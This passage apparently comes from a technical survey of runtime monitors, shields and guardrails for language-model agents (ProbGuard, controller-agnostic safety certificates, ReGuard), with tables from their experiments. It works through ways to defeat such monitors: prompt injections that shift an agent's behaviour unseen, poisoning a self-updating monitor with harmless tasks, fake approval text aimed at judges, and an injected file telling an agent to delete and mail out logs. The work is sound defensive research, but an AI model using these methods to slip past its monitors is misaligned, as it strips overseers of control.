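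| Intervention | Tolerated risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the share of unsafe runs by 65.37% relative to the unmonitored agent and kept 80.4% of the tasks that agent completed. Dantas and colleagues cite this reduction in their review as evidence for runtime monitoring, which they consider the most mature way to enforce safety rules. However, the figure comes from this one study.

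Stopping the agent worked less well than it appears to in the table. At a tolerated risk of 0.5, the monitor stopped about 37.5% of runs. Stopping the same share at random would have left about 25.4% of runs unsafe and 37.1% completed, so the monitor was only about four percentage points better than random stopping on each measure. At the strictest setting, it prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the successful ones.

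For the microwave, a hand-written rule would be simpler and stronger. Only the robot's own actions can cause the failure, so a shield that blocked the robot from switching on a microwave containing a fork, or from putting a fork into a running one, would always prevent it. Estimating probabilities is more useful in traffic, where a collision also depends on what other drivers do.

Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with the rule-based system AgentSpec. With ProbGuard, the language model processed 12.05% less text on average, because ProbGuard stopped some risky runs early. They give no unsafe rate for AgentSpec. Computing a probability during a household task took about 430 milliseconds. Computing the probabilities for all states in advance reduced the delay per decision to between 5 and 28 milliseconds, depending on the number of states.

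### An attacker who changes the chain

ProbGuard's estimates describe how the agent behaved when Wang and colleagues recorded it. A prompt injection changes that behaviour.

Suppose an injection raises the example agent's probability of failing at each step from 5% to 50% and lowers its probability of staying in the working state from 75% to 30%. Its probability of completing the task at each step remains 20%.

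| | Fails at each step | Completes at each step | Stays at each step | True failure probability | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.05/0.25 = 20% | 20% |
| Run with injection | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.5/0.7 = 71% | 20% |

The monitor still reports 20% because the predicates have the same values as before. With θ = 0.7 it does not intervene, although the agent now has a 71% chance of reaching an unsafe state. There is also less time to react, since half of the attacked runs fail at the next step. The PAC bound does not help, because more ordinary traces only bring the estimate closer to 20%.

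Wang and colleagues did not test the monitor under prompt injection. They describe its risk estimates as statistically grounded under standard assumptions. They acknowledge that the chain can become outdated even without an attacker, because the monitor's interventions change the agent's behaviour. As future work, they propose updating the chain continuously with new traces.

Continuous updating would track real changes in behaviour, but it would also let an attacker influence the estimate. Suppose the chain is estimated from 100 steps out of the working state, of which 5 led to failure and 20 to completion. An attacker who can start 80 harmless tasks that each finish in one step raises completions to 100. Ignoring smoothing, the estimated risk falls from 20% to 5/105, or less than 5%, although the agent is no safer in the tasks that matter.

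Including attacked runs in the training data is not enough either. If one run in ten contains the injection from the example, the overall failure rate is 0.9 · 20% + 0.1 · 71%, or about 25%. The monitor then reports 25% for every run, which is too high for ordinary runs and much too low for attacked ones.

Another predicate could record whether the agent has read external text. Runs in which it has would then get their own, probably higher, risk estimate. But harmless and hostile pages would still lead to the same state, and the estimate for that state would depend on which attacks the training data happened to contain.

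Another weakness is that ProbGuard updates its state only after an action, so its estimate cannot reflect decisions made between actions. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) finds that models which reason before acting make part of the decision to follow an injection during that reasoning, after they have read the injected text. The same study tested a monitor that simulates the agent's next actions in the current run and has GPT-5 judge them, whereas ProbGuard relies on averages over earlier runs. Even without information about the injection, this monitor never fell significantly short of the best that any monitor could do at that point.

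*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on monitoring language models while they run, suggests *distributionally robust* monitors for conditions that differ from the training data. Such a monitor allows the true probabilities to differ from the learned ones by up to a chosen amount and reports the worst result within that range. In the example, if up to 10 percentage points of probability may move from one kind of step to another, the worst case is that all 10 move from completion to failure, which makes the risk 0.15/0.25 = 60%.

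If the allowance is 20 points, all of the probability of completion can move to failure, and the reported risk is 100%. The injection in the example moved 45 points. A monitor with an allowance that large would always report a 100% risk of failure from the working state, which is also the result of the safety game.

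## Worst-case safety certificates learned from tool-call data

Prompt injection makes ProbGuard's estimates wrong because each probability combines the agent's choice of action with the effect of that action. An injection changes the choice but usually not the effect. For example, a file system deletes a file in the same way whether or not an injection prompted the call.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, construct a shield and a certificate, which is an upper limit on the probability that an agent behind the shield enters F during a task. They estimate the effects of each tool call from logs and assume that the agent always makes the most harmful call the shield permits. The limit therefore applies to every agent behind the shield, and a company can replace its language model without computing a new limit.

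### Transcripts, tool calls and HALT

A language-model agent bases its choices on its transcript, which contains every prompt, call and reply so far. Baheri and Wei reduce the transcript to a state made up of a few true-or-false predicates, as ProbGuard does. In their file-system test, the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has obtained confirmation and whether it has issued a destructive call.

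The actions are types of tool call, such as "read" or "delete". A type can also include information about the call's arguments, such as whether a path lies in the production system. Any other detail of a call that affects safety has to appear in the state.

F contains the states in which irreversible harm has occurred, and the system never leaves F once it enters. The HALT action ends the task and hands control to a human. The shield lists the permitted actions for each state and always includes HALT, so the agent always has a permitted action.

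HALT counts as safe but not as finishing the task. Baheri and Wei call their specification reach-avoid, but the certificate only bounds the probability of entering F and guarantees nothing about reaching T.

### What the attacker chooses

Suppose for now that the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ is known for every state s and action a. Let pₖ(s) be the highest probability of entering F within k more calls that any agent behind the shield can cause. The agent may use the whole transcript, choose at random and change its behaviour over time. Baheri and Wei prove that none of this allows it to do more harm than an agent that considers only the current state and the number of calls left. The worst case therefore follows a simple recursion:

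p₀(s) = 1 if s is in F, and 0 otherwise
pₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. The value stays at 1 in F and at 0 after HALT.

In practice nobody knows P. Baheri and Wei therefore surround each estimated distribution with an uncertainty set C(s, a), which contains all the distributions that the logs do not rule out. They then compute a bound B by taking a second maximum over this set, starting from B₀ = p₀:

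Bₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · Bₖ₋₁(s′)

Both maxima are over the attacker's choices, first of the tool call and then of the probabilities of its results. The result is then drawn at random from those probabilities, whereas in a safety game the attacker chooses it too. The defender chooses only the shield, which is fixed before the task begins.

A model with uncertain probabilities of this kind is a *robust Markov decision process*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a common version as a game in which a decision maker picks the action and an adversary then picks the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes its shield from that version, with the agent taking the safest action against the worst probabilities. This computation shows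 whether the agent can continue safely, while Baheri and Wei's shows how much harm a hijacked agent could still do.

The recursion lets the attacker choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, and choose again at every step. Because the real probabilities are fixed, this freedom can make the bound too high but not too low. The freedom also keeps the computation manageable, since Grand-Clément explains that the problem is generally hard when the choices in different states depend on each other.

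### Uncertainty sets from ordinary logs

For each state and action, the designer must list every next state the call could lead to. The logs supply the probabilities but not this list, because a result that has never occurred may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can rule out a transition without a further assumption, such as a known minimum probability for every transition that exists.

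Logs from a working agent are also not independent samples, because earlier results affect what the agent does next. For example, if an agent repeats a call until it first succeeds, and each attempt fails half the time, the average share of failures per log is about 31% over many logs, not 50%, because every log ends with a success. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a counterexample showing that samples can also be dependent when the learner sees only abstract states.

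Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by fixing a number of observations n₀ for each state and action before anyone examines the logs. The estimate uses only the first n₀ results. Whether a result counts is therefore settled before it occurs, which is all the proof requires. If the logs contain fewer than n₀ results for a state and action, the uncertainty set includes every distribution over the candidates, so the attacker can assign probability 1 to the worst candidate.

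Otherwise, the set contains the distributions whose probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most r in total, where

r = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here m is the number of candidates, R is the number of state-action pairs with more than one candidate, and δ is the accepted probability that some set misses the truth. A call with a single candidate has no uncertainty. Quadrupling the number of observations halves r. Adding unnecessary candidates only widens the set, but omitting a possible one invalidates the guarantee.

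### One step of the bound

Suppose a maintenance agent has a working state, a failure state F, in which it has destroyed a database, and a halted state. In the working state it can "write", "delete" or HALT. Writing and deleting can each lead back to the working state or to F, so m = 2 and R = 2. The designer chooses δ = 0.05 and n₀ = 2,000. Of the first 2,000 recorded writes, 20 led to F. The agent never chose "delete".

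For "write", r = √(0.001 · ln 80) = 0.066. The attacker raises the risk by moving probability from the safe result to the failure. Each unit moved changes both probabilities, so the attacker can move at most r/2, or 3.3 percentage points. The worst-case probability that a write causes a failure is therefore 1% + 3.3% = 4.3%. For "delete", it is 100% because there are no observations.

With one call left, the bound is 100% if the shield permits "delete" and 4.3% if it does not. With two calls left and "delete" forbidden, it is

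B₂ = 0.043 · 1 + 0.957 · 0.043 = 0.084

With three calls left, the bound is 12.4%. If the designer accepts a risk of at most ε = 10%, the shield can permit writing in a two-call task but not in a three-call task. With 8,000 observations and the same share of failures, the three-call bound would fall to 7.8%. If the true failure rate is 1% per write, the actual risk over three calls is 3.0%.

### What the theorem guarantees

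The theorem applies to a task of at most H executed calls, under these conditions:

1. Given the state and the action, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the earlier transcript or on time.
2. The system never leaves F.
3. HALT leads to a safe final state from every state outside F.
4. The probabilities do not depend on which agent chose the action.
5. Each candidate list contains every next state that can occur.
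6. The designer fixes the observation numbers in advance, as described above.
7. The agent executes only actions that the shield permits.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the content of the logs, the following holds for every state s, every k up to H and every agent behind the shield:

actual probability of entering F within k calls ≤ pₖ(s) ≤ Bₖ(s)

If the bound for the starting state is at most ε, every such agent therefore has a failure probability of at most ε.

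The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every uncertainty set contains its true distribution. When this holds, replacing the true distribution with the worst one in the set never lowers the result at any step of the recursion. Whether the sets contain the true distributions does not depend on the shield, so the designer can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it.

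The guarantee also covers agents that change their behavior after a refusal, an effect that estimates from unshielded runs can miss. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reran 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a language model to judge each call. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 29 tasks and only with the gate in 22 others. Ray concludes that runs without a gate cannot generally be used to predict how well the gate will work, because blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next.

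The risk limit ε applies to a whole task from its starting state, so this shield, unlike one for a safety game, may let the agent enter a state from which an attacker can force a failure if the probability of reaching it is low enough. The limit also applies to each task separately. With a limit of 5% per task, an attacker who can target 50 tasks may have up to a 92% chance of causing at least one failure.

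Condition 3 needs particular care because, in the payment game, HALT in state 1 does not recall the queued payment, and the bank may still pay the fraudster. A designer who assumed HALT was safe there could get a shield that permits "queue" in state 0 and only HALT in state 1, with a certified risk of zero. The release agent has the same problem once a rollout has started.

### The greedy search for a shield

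A shield that permits only HALT always qualifies. The agent stops at once, so its bound is zero if it starts outside F, whatever ε the designer chose. Baheri and Wei therefore look for a shield that forbids as little as possible while keeping the bound at or below ε. Their search works as follows:

1. Permit every action in every state and compute the bound.
2. If the bound is above ε, find the most harmful permitted action other than HALT in each state that a worst-case agent would visit.
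3. Compute what the bound would be after forbidding each of these actions in its state.
4. Forbid one of them and repeat.

The search gives priority to a removal that brings the bound down to ε or less. If there is none, it picks the one that lowers the bound most relative to its penalty. The penalty is how often a reference agent working towards the goal uses that action, plus a small constant. If the search only counted removals, the smallest solution would often be to isolate the starting state. With these penalties, it tends to block access to the hazard instead. It also favors removals that leave some route to the goal, but does not guarantee that one remains.

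The search always ends with a certified shield, because after enough removals only HALT remains. This shield may not be the least restrictive one, because the search never restores an action it removed early, even if later removals make that action harmless. Checking all combinations is impractical. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) proved in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that a closely related problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

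There may also be no single best shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and one that certainly causes a failure. If the accepted risk is 50%, a shield can permit the dangerous action in either state but not in both. Whichever state it chooses, it blocks an agent that takes the dangerous action only in the other state, even though that agent stays within the risk limit. Heck and colleagues prove that in such systems no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone, although both are possible when the accepted risk is zero.

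Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent declare, with each action, how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example, the agent could assign all the risk to one state and none to the other, and this would determine which dangerous action the shield permits. Baheri and Wei's shield needs no such declaration, so it works with an unmodified language model, but it must fix the division in advance.

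### Tests with known risks

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid where they could compute the true risk. F is the central 3 × 3 block, and the start and goal are in opposite corners. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and a task lasts at most 16 steps. Without a shield, the worst agent enters F with probability close to 1.

They built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes with ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The certified upper bound on risk was 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. They then ran three agents for 40,000 episodes each. The adversarial agent, which played the most harmful permitted moves, entered F in 1.0% of episodes. The random agent and the competent agent, which headed for the goal, had rates of 0.000.

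They also drew 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a shield from each. The true worst-case risk stayed below both the certificate and ε every time.

| Episodes in the logs | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk rises with more data because narrower uncertainty sets let the shield permit more actions. The certificates are very conservative, so the agent has fewer actions to choose from. In the first test, the shield forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the observations instead of discarding the surplus.

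The second environment was a simulated file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation and then write to the production system, within ten executed calls. The tools were read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and HALT. The agent could cause harm by using chmod to gain access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either.

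Baheri and Wei compared five shields built from these logs, averaging over 200 repetitions with ε = 0.05. The results against an adversarial agent follow.

| Shield | Certified risk | Adversary's actual risk | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logging agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
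| Bayesian intervals | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed 99% of tasks with each shield in place. The shield that treated the estimates as exact failed because it assigned the unseen hazards a probability of zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues saw a milder version of this error in video-game environments, where shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few.

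Baheri and Wei's shield blocked about four of the 96 state-action pairs. Since the certified risk was zero, these blocks probably cut off almost every route to F through the candidate next states. Solving a safety game on the same candidates would probably have produced a similar shield without probabilities, so the grid is the better test of the method's statistical part.

### Tests with language models

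Next, Baheri and Wei replaced the scripted agent with language models but kept the shield built from the scripted agent's logs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. These six agents and the scripted one ran 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

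When a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and prompted the model again. A fourth consecutive block led to HALT. Blocked proposals did not count towards the ten calls because they changed nothing in the environment, although each retry has a drawback, as with the release agent.

| Agent | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
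|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

With the shield in place, no agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. For a single agent, 150 safe episodes show only that its unsafe rate is at most 2%, with 95% confidence.

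At temperature 0, the largest model was unsafe only when attacked, and the injection succeeded in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield stopped every attack by blocking only the injected "delete". The middle model often tried to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield refused, the model went back to get the confirmation, so the shield raised its success rate. At temperature 0, the smallest model always began with the forbidden chmod and never succeeded, but it always halted safely.

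These models are small and the injection was a single fixed text, so the runs provide little evidence about skilled attackers. The adversarial agent in the comparison of shields was a harder test because it searched for the most harmful permitted calls. However, Baheri and Wei built both environments themselves, with predicates that fit those environments. The results confirm that the method works when its conditions hold, but do not establish whether a real agent would meet them.

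### Facts that the predicates omit

Logs from harmless runs are enough if they cover normal work and an attack changes only which type of call the agent makes. If the agent never made a certain call in some state during those runs, the method has too few observations of that call there, so it assumes the worst candidate result.

The certificate can be wrong, however, when an attacker uses a familiar call in an unfamiliar way. Suppose the action type "send" does not record the recipient, and the logs contain 4,000 messages to colleagues, none of which leaked anything. With the other settings of the maintenance example, the certified risk of one "send" would be 2.3%. But a hijacked agent that sends the data to an outsider causes a leak every time. The certificate is wrong because the result depends on the recipient, which neither the state nor the action records. More harmless logs would lower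 the certified risk further.

Baheri and Wei suggest testing for missing facts by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and action are known. The test found no such dependence in the 160 state-action pairs it could check on the grid or in the 15 it could check in the file system. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test detected dependence in 4 of 7 pairs. But if the logs contain only messages to colleagues, the recipient never varies, so the test cannot detect that the recipient matters. Baheri and Wei acknowledge that passing the test does not certify a set of predicates, although failing it can refute one.

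They also show how to allow for limited hidden dependence. If the history can change the next-state distribution by at most η, measured in the same way as r, widening every uncertainty set by η restores the guarantee and raises the bound by at most Hη/2. For a ten-call task, η = 0.01 could add 5 percentage points, which is the entire risk limit in the file-system test. When the confirmation predicate was removed, the largest measured difference was 0.18, which could add 90 points. The allowance therefore helps with small imperfections but not with a missing fact that an attacker can exploit.

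An attacker may also influence the predicates, as with the invoice agent's translation function. In the file-system test, each read obtained confirmation with probability 0.5, regardless of the injection. If a hostile file could contain a convincing fake confirmation, the logged probability would no longer apply. Ray tested 11 language-model judges by adding a short text to their input that claimed an administrator's prior approval. For eight of them, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

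When an attacker can influence a call's results but the predicates remain accurate, the designer can ignore that call's logs and let its uncertainty set include every distribution over the candidates. The attacker then chooses the result, as in a safety game. Calls that an attacker cannot influence keep their estimated probabilities.

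## ReGuard: a guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

Baheri and Wei's certificate requires a HALT action that leads to safety from every state outside F, but a moving car has no such action. If a language model is steering the car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its output, nothing steers the car and it hits the obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) use this case in *From Refusal to Recovery* to argue that a refusal can cause harm. Most guardrails for language models detect and block dangerous outputs without specifying what the system should do next.

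ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail") replaces a dangerous action with one it has learned to use to escape danger. The researchers chose driving because they could compute a nearly ideal guardrail there and compare ReGuard with it, and they do not suggest that language models should drive cars.

Refusals also have a downside for software agents that can safely stop. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails on a coding agent. The guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 cases, but 55 runs lost harmless work that the agent could have completed. The paper identifies continuing safely after a guardrail triggers as the main remaining challenge.

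### A safe set over text

The *world state* s contains the relevant facts, such as the car's position and heading or the contents of a shopping cart. The agent receives only a *text observation* of s, for example that the first obstacle is 26 m away and 34 degrees to the left. The agent replies in text, and a program or a person turns the reply into a physical action, which changes the world state.

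The agent bases its reply on a *latent state* z, the language model's internal encoding of the recent observations and its own earlier actions. The latent safety filters for robots similarly work with compressed camera images. The agent's history is text and can go back as far as the model's context window allows.

The failure margin g(s) depends on the world state and not on the wording of any message. For a shopping agent with a budget, it is the budget minus the cart total. A text classifier might approve a polite message that overspends, but the margin is negative all the same. (Pandya and colleagues use the letter ℓ for this margin, which stands for the target margin here.)

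The *maximal safe set* contains every latent state from which some way of acting keeps the world out of F forever. As in collision avoidance, these are the states whose value V(z) is zero or more. The paper's Bellman equation for V is

V(z) = max over text actions a of Q(z, a)
Q(z, a) = min{ g(s′), E[V(z′)] }

Here s′ and z′ are the world state and the latent state after the action, and E is the average over how the world may change and what text the agent may then receive. The equation has the same form as the collision-avoidance equation, except that the choice is among pieces of text and an average replaces the attacker's minimum.

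All three parts of the shield come from the function Q. The *monitor* computes Q(z, a) for the action the agent proposes. The *fallback policy* picks the action with the highest Q. The *switching rule* carries out the proposed action if its Q is above zero and the fallback action otherwise. If the Q values were exact, the shield would not intervene until the last moment at which recovery is still possible.

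### Learning the values token by token

ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as any language model does. Pandya and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning until these scores approximate Q. The same network can then serve as both monitor and fallback, using the sign of a score to give the verdict and the highest score to choose the replacement.

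A steering answer is a single letter, but a sentence of advice may take up to 50 tokens, and the world does not change until the sentence is complete. Training therefore applies the new margin and the discount factor of 0.99 in the discounted safety equation only to the token that ends the answer. Earlier tokens keep the old margin and have no discount, so a longer sentence is not discounted more than a short one.

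Llama 3 models choose from 128,256 tokens, and a learner that pursued only safety among all of them would soon produce gibberish. Pandya and colleagues therefore restrict the choice to the smallest set of tokens that together have 90% of the probability under the original model. They avoid the usual remedy, which is to penalise the model for moving away from its original scores, because the penalty would shift the values and could turn a negative one positive, making the sign meaningless.

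For whole sentences even this restriction was not enough. In the driver-advice task, ReGuard therefore blends two scores at run time and draws each token with probability proportional to

exp( (base score + β · Q) / T )

where the base score comes from the original Llama model. The temperature T controls how random the choice is and equals 1. The weight β is 38, because the base scores are typically between 20 and 30 while the safety values are mostly below 1.

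Suppose the base model has only two candidates, "maybe" with a score of 25 and "now" with a score of 23, and their safety values are 0.02 and 0.10. The base model would choose "now" 12% of the time. After blending, the scores are 25.76 and 26.80, and the probability of "now" rises to 74%. In the theory, the fallback always takes the action with the highest safety value, but here it would still choose "maybe" 26% of the time. With β = 0, the fallback would write exactly as the base model does.

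### Driving from a text description

In the driving task, a car that cannot brake travels at a constant 10 m/s along a road 60 m wide with two round obstacles. Every half second the model chooses to steer left, straight or right. F contains the states where the car has collided or left the road, and T contains the states beyond a finish line 90 m down the road.

Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard for this task with the reach-avoid version of the equation. A guardrail trained only for safety could keep the car driving in circles, since the road has room for its 12 m turning radius.

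In the first experiment, each guardrail steered the car all the time. The comparison included an ideal guardrail that receives the exact position and heading as numbers, several large models that were prompted without further training, and two versions of the same small Llama model trained on verdicts about single actions.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal guardrail with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
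| Llama 1B trained to copy the ideal guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 1B trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The ideal guardrail also fails sometimes, probably because no guardrail could succeed from some starting positions. ReGuard's success rate is within eight percentage points of the ideal guardrail's. For the two versions trained on single actions, success depended heavily on the source of the training signal. The version that copied the ideal guardrail worked well, but a designer who already had the ideal guardrail would not need the copy. When a language model judged the actions instead, success fell by almost half.

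The comparison models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would drive if it had time to reason.

ReGuard is less reliable as a monitor than its driving results suggest. For each proposed action, Pandya and colleagues checked whether ReGuard's own fallback could keep the car safe after the car took that action. The monitor had classified as safe 99% of the actions after which the fallback succeeded, but also 44% of those after which it failed (a true-negative rate of 56%).

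Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates what the fallback can do. Its classifications of states as safe or unsafe agree almost perfectly with those of the ideal guardrail (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). The monitor has in effect learned when a highly skilled fallback could still recover, but the actual fallback is less skilled. A designer could compensate by intervening at a threshold above zero, though this would lead to more interventions.

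GPT-5 made the opposite error. It recognised 92% of the unsafe actions but only 2% of the safe ones, so as a monitor it would have overridden almost all of the agent's actions.

### Why a one-step monitor intervenes too late

In a second driving test, three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters drove the car, and a guardrail stepped in only when its monitor raised an alarm. Pandya and colleagues used the same ReGuard model for all three drivers without retraining. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe. Because the original LlamaGuard had not been trained on driving tasks, they trained an equivalent classifier on 200,000 examples, each labeled by whether the next state was a failure.

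ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because each alarm ended the simulation, which counted as neither a success nor a failure. A real car would have kept moving after the alarm. LlamaGuard's success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected drivers.

Giving LlamaGuard a fallback did not help much either, because its alarm came too late for any fallback to recover. This was true even when the fallback was the model that copies the ideal guardrail, which reaches the goal 81.9% of the time by itself.

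The geometry of the task shows why. The obstacles have a radius of 10 m. Suppose the car is heading straight for the centre of one and turns as sharply as it can. It then follows a circle of radius 12 m, whose centre is 12 m to the side of the car. The car clears the obstacle only if the centres of the two circles are at least 12 + 10 = 22 m apart. By Pythagoras, it must start the turn at least

√(22² − 12²) = 18.4 m

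from the centre of the obstacle, or 8.4 m from its edge.

The car moves 5 m per step. A monitor that checks only the next state therefore doesn't flag driving straight until the car is less than 5 m from the edge, when even the sharpest turn ends in a collision. A monitor that uses the value function flags driving straight if the step would leave the car less than 8.4 m from the edge, so it raises the alarm once the car is within 13.4 m. The stretch between 5 m and 8.4 m from the edge belongs to the backward reachable set, like the queued payment in state 1 of the payment game.

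### A shopping cart with five removals

The second task takes place on a simulated shopping site. The cart's total starts above the $50 budget, and the agent may remove at most five items before checkout. Only the margin at checkout counts, because the margin is already negative at the start.

One of the starting carts shows how an agent can lose long before checkout. It holds seven items totaling $469.89, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. After five removals, the two remaining items may cost at most $50 together. In the step-by-step account by Pandya and colleagues, the unprotected 8-billion-parameter Llama model removed the items priced at $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, in that order, and checked out at $118.98.

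The third removal decided the outcome. Before it, the agent could still have finished with the two cheapest items for $31.46, but afterward the cheapest remaining pair cost $34.00 + $16.99 = $50.99, 99 cents too much. Every removal lowered the total, so a monitor that only checked whether the total was falling would have approved all five. ReGuard kept the $23.95 and $16.99 items, for a total of $40.94.

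ReGuard stayed within budget on seven of eight starting carts (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without any special training. The Llama models without the guardrail stayed within budget on four or five. With so few carts, a difference of two or three is weak evidence. GPT-4o's result suggests that a sufficiently capable general model may not need special training for familiar tasks like this one. The test measures safety but doesn't measure whether the user wanted the items that remained, which is much of what a shopper would count as finishing the task.

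### Advice to a simulated driver

In the third task, the guardrail can influence the car only by writing a sentence of advice to the driver, which decides what to do. The driver is another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two versions. One has no particular personality, and the other follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise does the opposite.

| Driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Failed | Steps with advice |
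|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 44.9% | 54.7% | – |
| Ordinary | when the monitor intervenes | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | none | 26.4% | 67.8% | – |
| Heeds only urgent advice | when the monitor intervenes | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard adapted its wording to the driver. In one run, its message to the ordinary driver was that steering left would lead towards the goal, while its message to the other driver warned of the danger ahead and gave the direction in capital letters.

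These trials test ReGuard's persuasion more than its judgement, because Pandya and colleagues included in its prompt the correct steering action, as computed by the ideal guardrail, and a description of how the driver would react. In a separate trial with advice at every step, the ordinary driver succeeded 84.9% of the time with ReGuard and 82.4% with the untrained Llama model, which was given the same correct actions. Most of the benefit for this driver therefore came from having the correct action. Training made more difference for the driver who needed urgency, whose success rate rose from 42.9% to 53.3%.

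With either driver, ReGuard did much better when it gave advice at every step than when it gave advice only when the monitor triggered it. This fits the low true-negative rate in the driving task, since a monitor that approves too many actions fails to trigger advice when it is needed.

The margin rewards only safe outcomes, so training does not penalize ReGuard for exaggerating. An adviser that called every situation an emergency would score well with the second driver, but human drivers would probably learn to ignore it.

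### What the average leaves out

ReGuard can replace any proposal, and in the payment game this ability made a hostile model no more dangerous than a cooperative one. But that result requires correct values and a worst case over everything else the defender does not control, and ReGuard has neither.

The Bellman equation averages over the world's responses. Suppose one action leaves a shopper $5 under budget with probability 90% and $10 over with probability 10%. Its average value is +3.5, so the monitor approves it. Another action leaves the shopper $1 under budget with probability 99% and $100 over with probability 1%. Its average is −0.01, so the monitor rejects it, although it is one-tenth as likely to fail. A positive value therefore guarantees neither safety nor a low probability of failure. An attacker who could choose the outcome would make the first action fail every time.

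Pandya and colleagues briefly address the worst case in a footnote. The same text may be compatible with several world states, and a latent state should then count as safe only if none of them lies in F. They note that this robust version corresponds to the minimax value function known from control engineering, but for simplicity they treat each latent state as representing a single world state. If an attacker also controlled the world's responses, a minimum would replace the average in the Bellman equation, as in collision avoidance. They did not train this version. Their experiments also do little to test the single-state simplification, because the driving text includes the car's position and heading and the shopping page lists every price.

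No experiment includes a deliberate attacker. The drivers that ReGuard protected were weak models making unintentional mistakes. The conference version of the paper, which Pandya and colleagues published in July 2026, reports the same three tasks. A hijacked model could search for dangerous actions that the monitor wrongly approves. ReGuard is also a language model that reads the same text as the agent, so a dishonest seller could put a false cart total into a product name, and the guardrail might treat it as the real total.

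Two members of the team studied worst-case safety for robots. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter for a simulated four-legged robot together with an opponent that pushes it. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials against the learned opponent. A filter that switches to the fallback only when the worst-case value turns negative raised this to 38%. A new filter that limits how much of the safety value each action may use up kept the robot safe in all 50 trials.

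The learned values are approximate, so a filter that acts only when the value reaches zero has no room for error. ReGuard also switches only when the value reaches zero, and its values leave out the worst case that both of these filters include.

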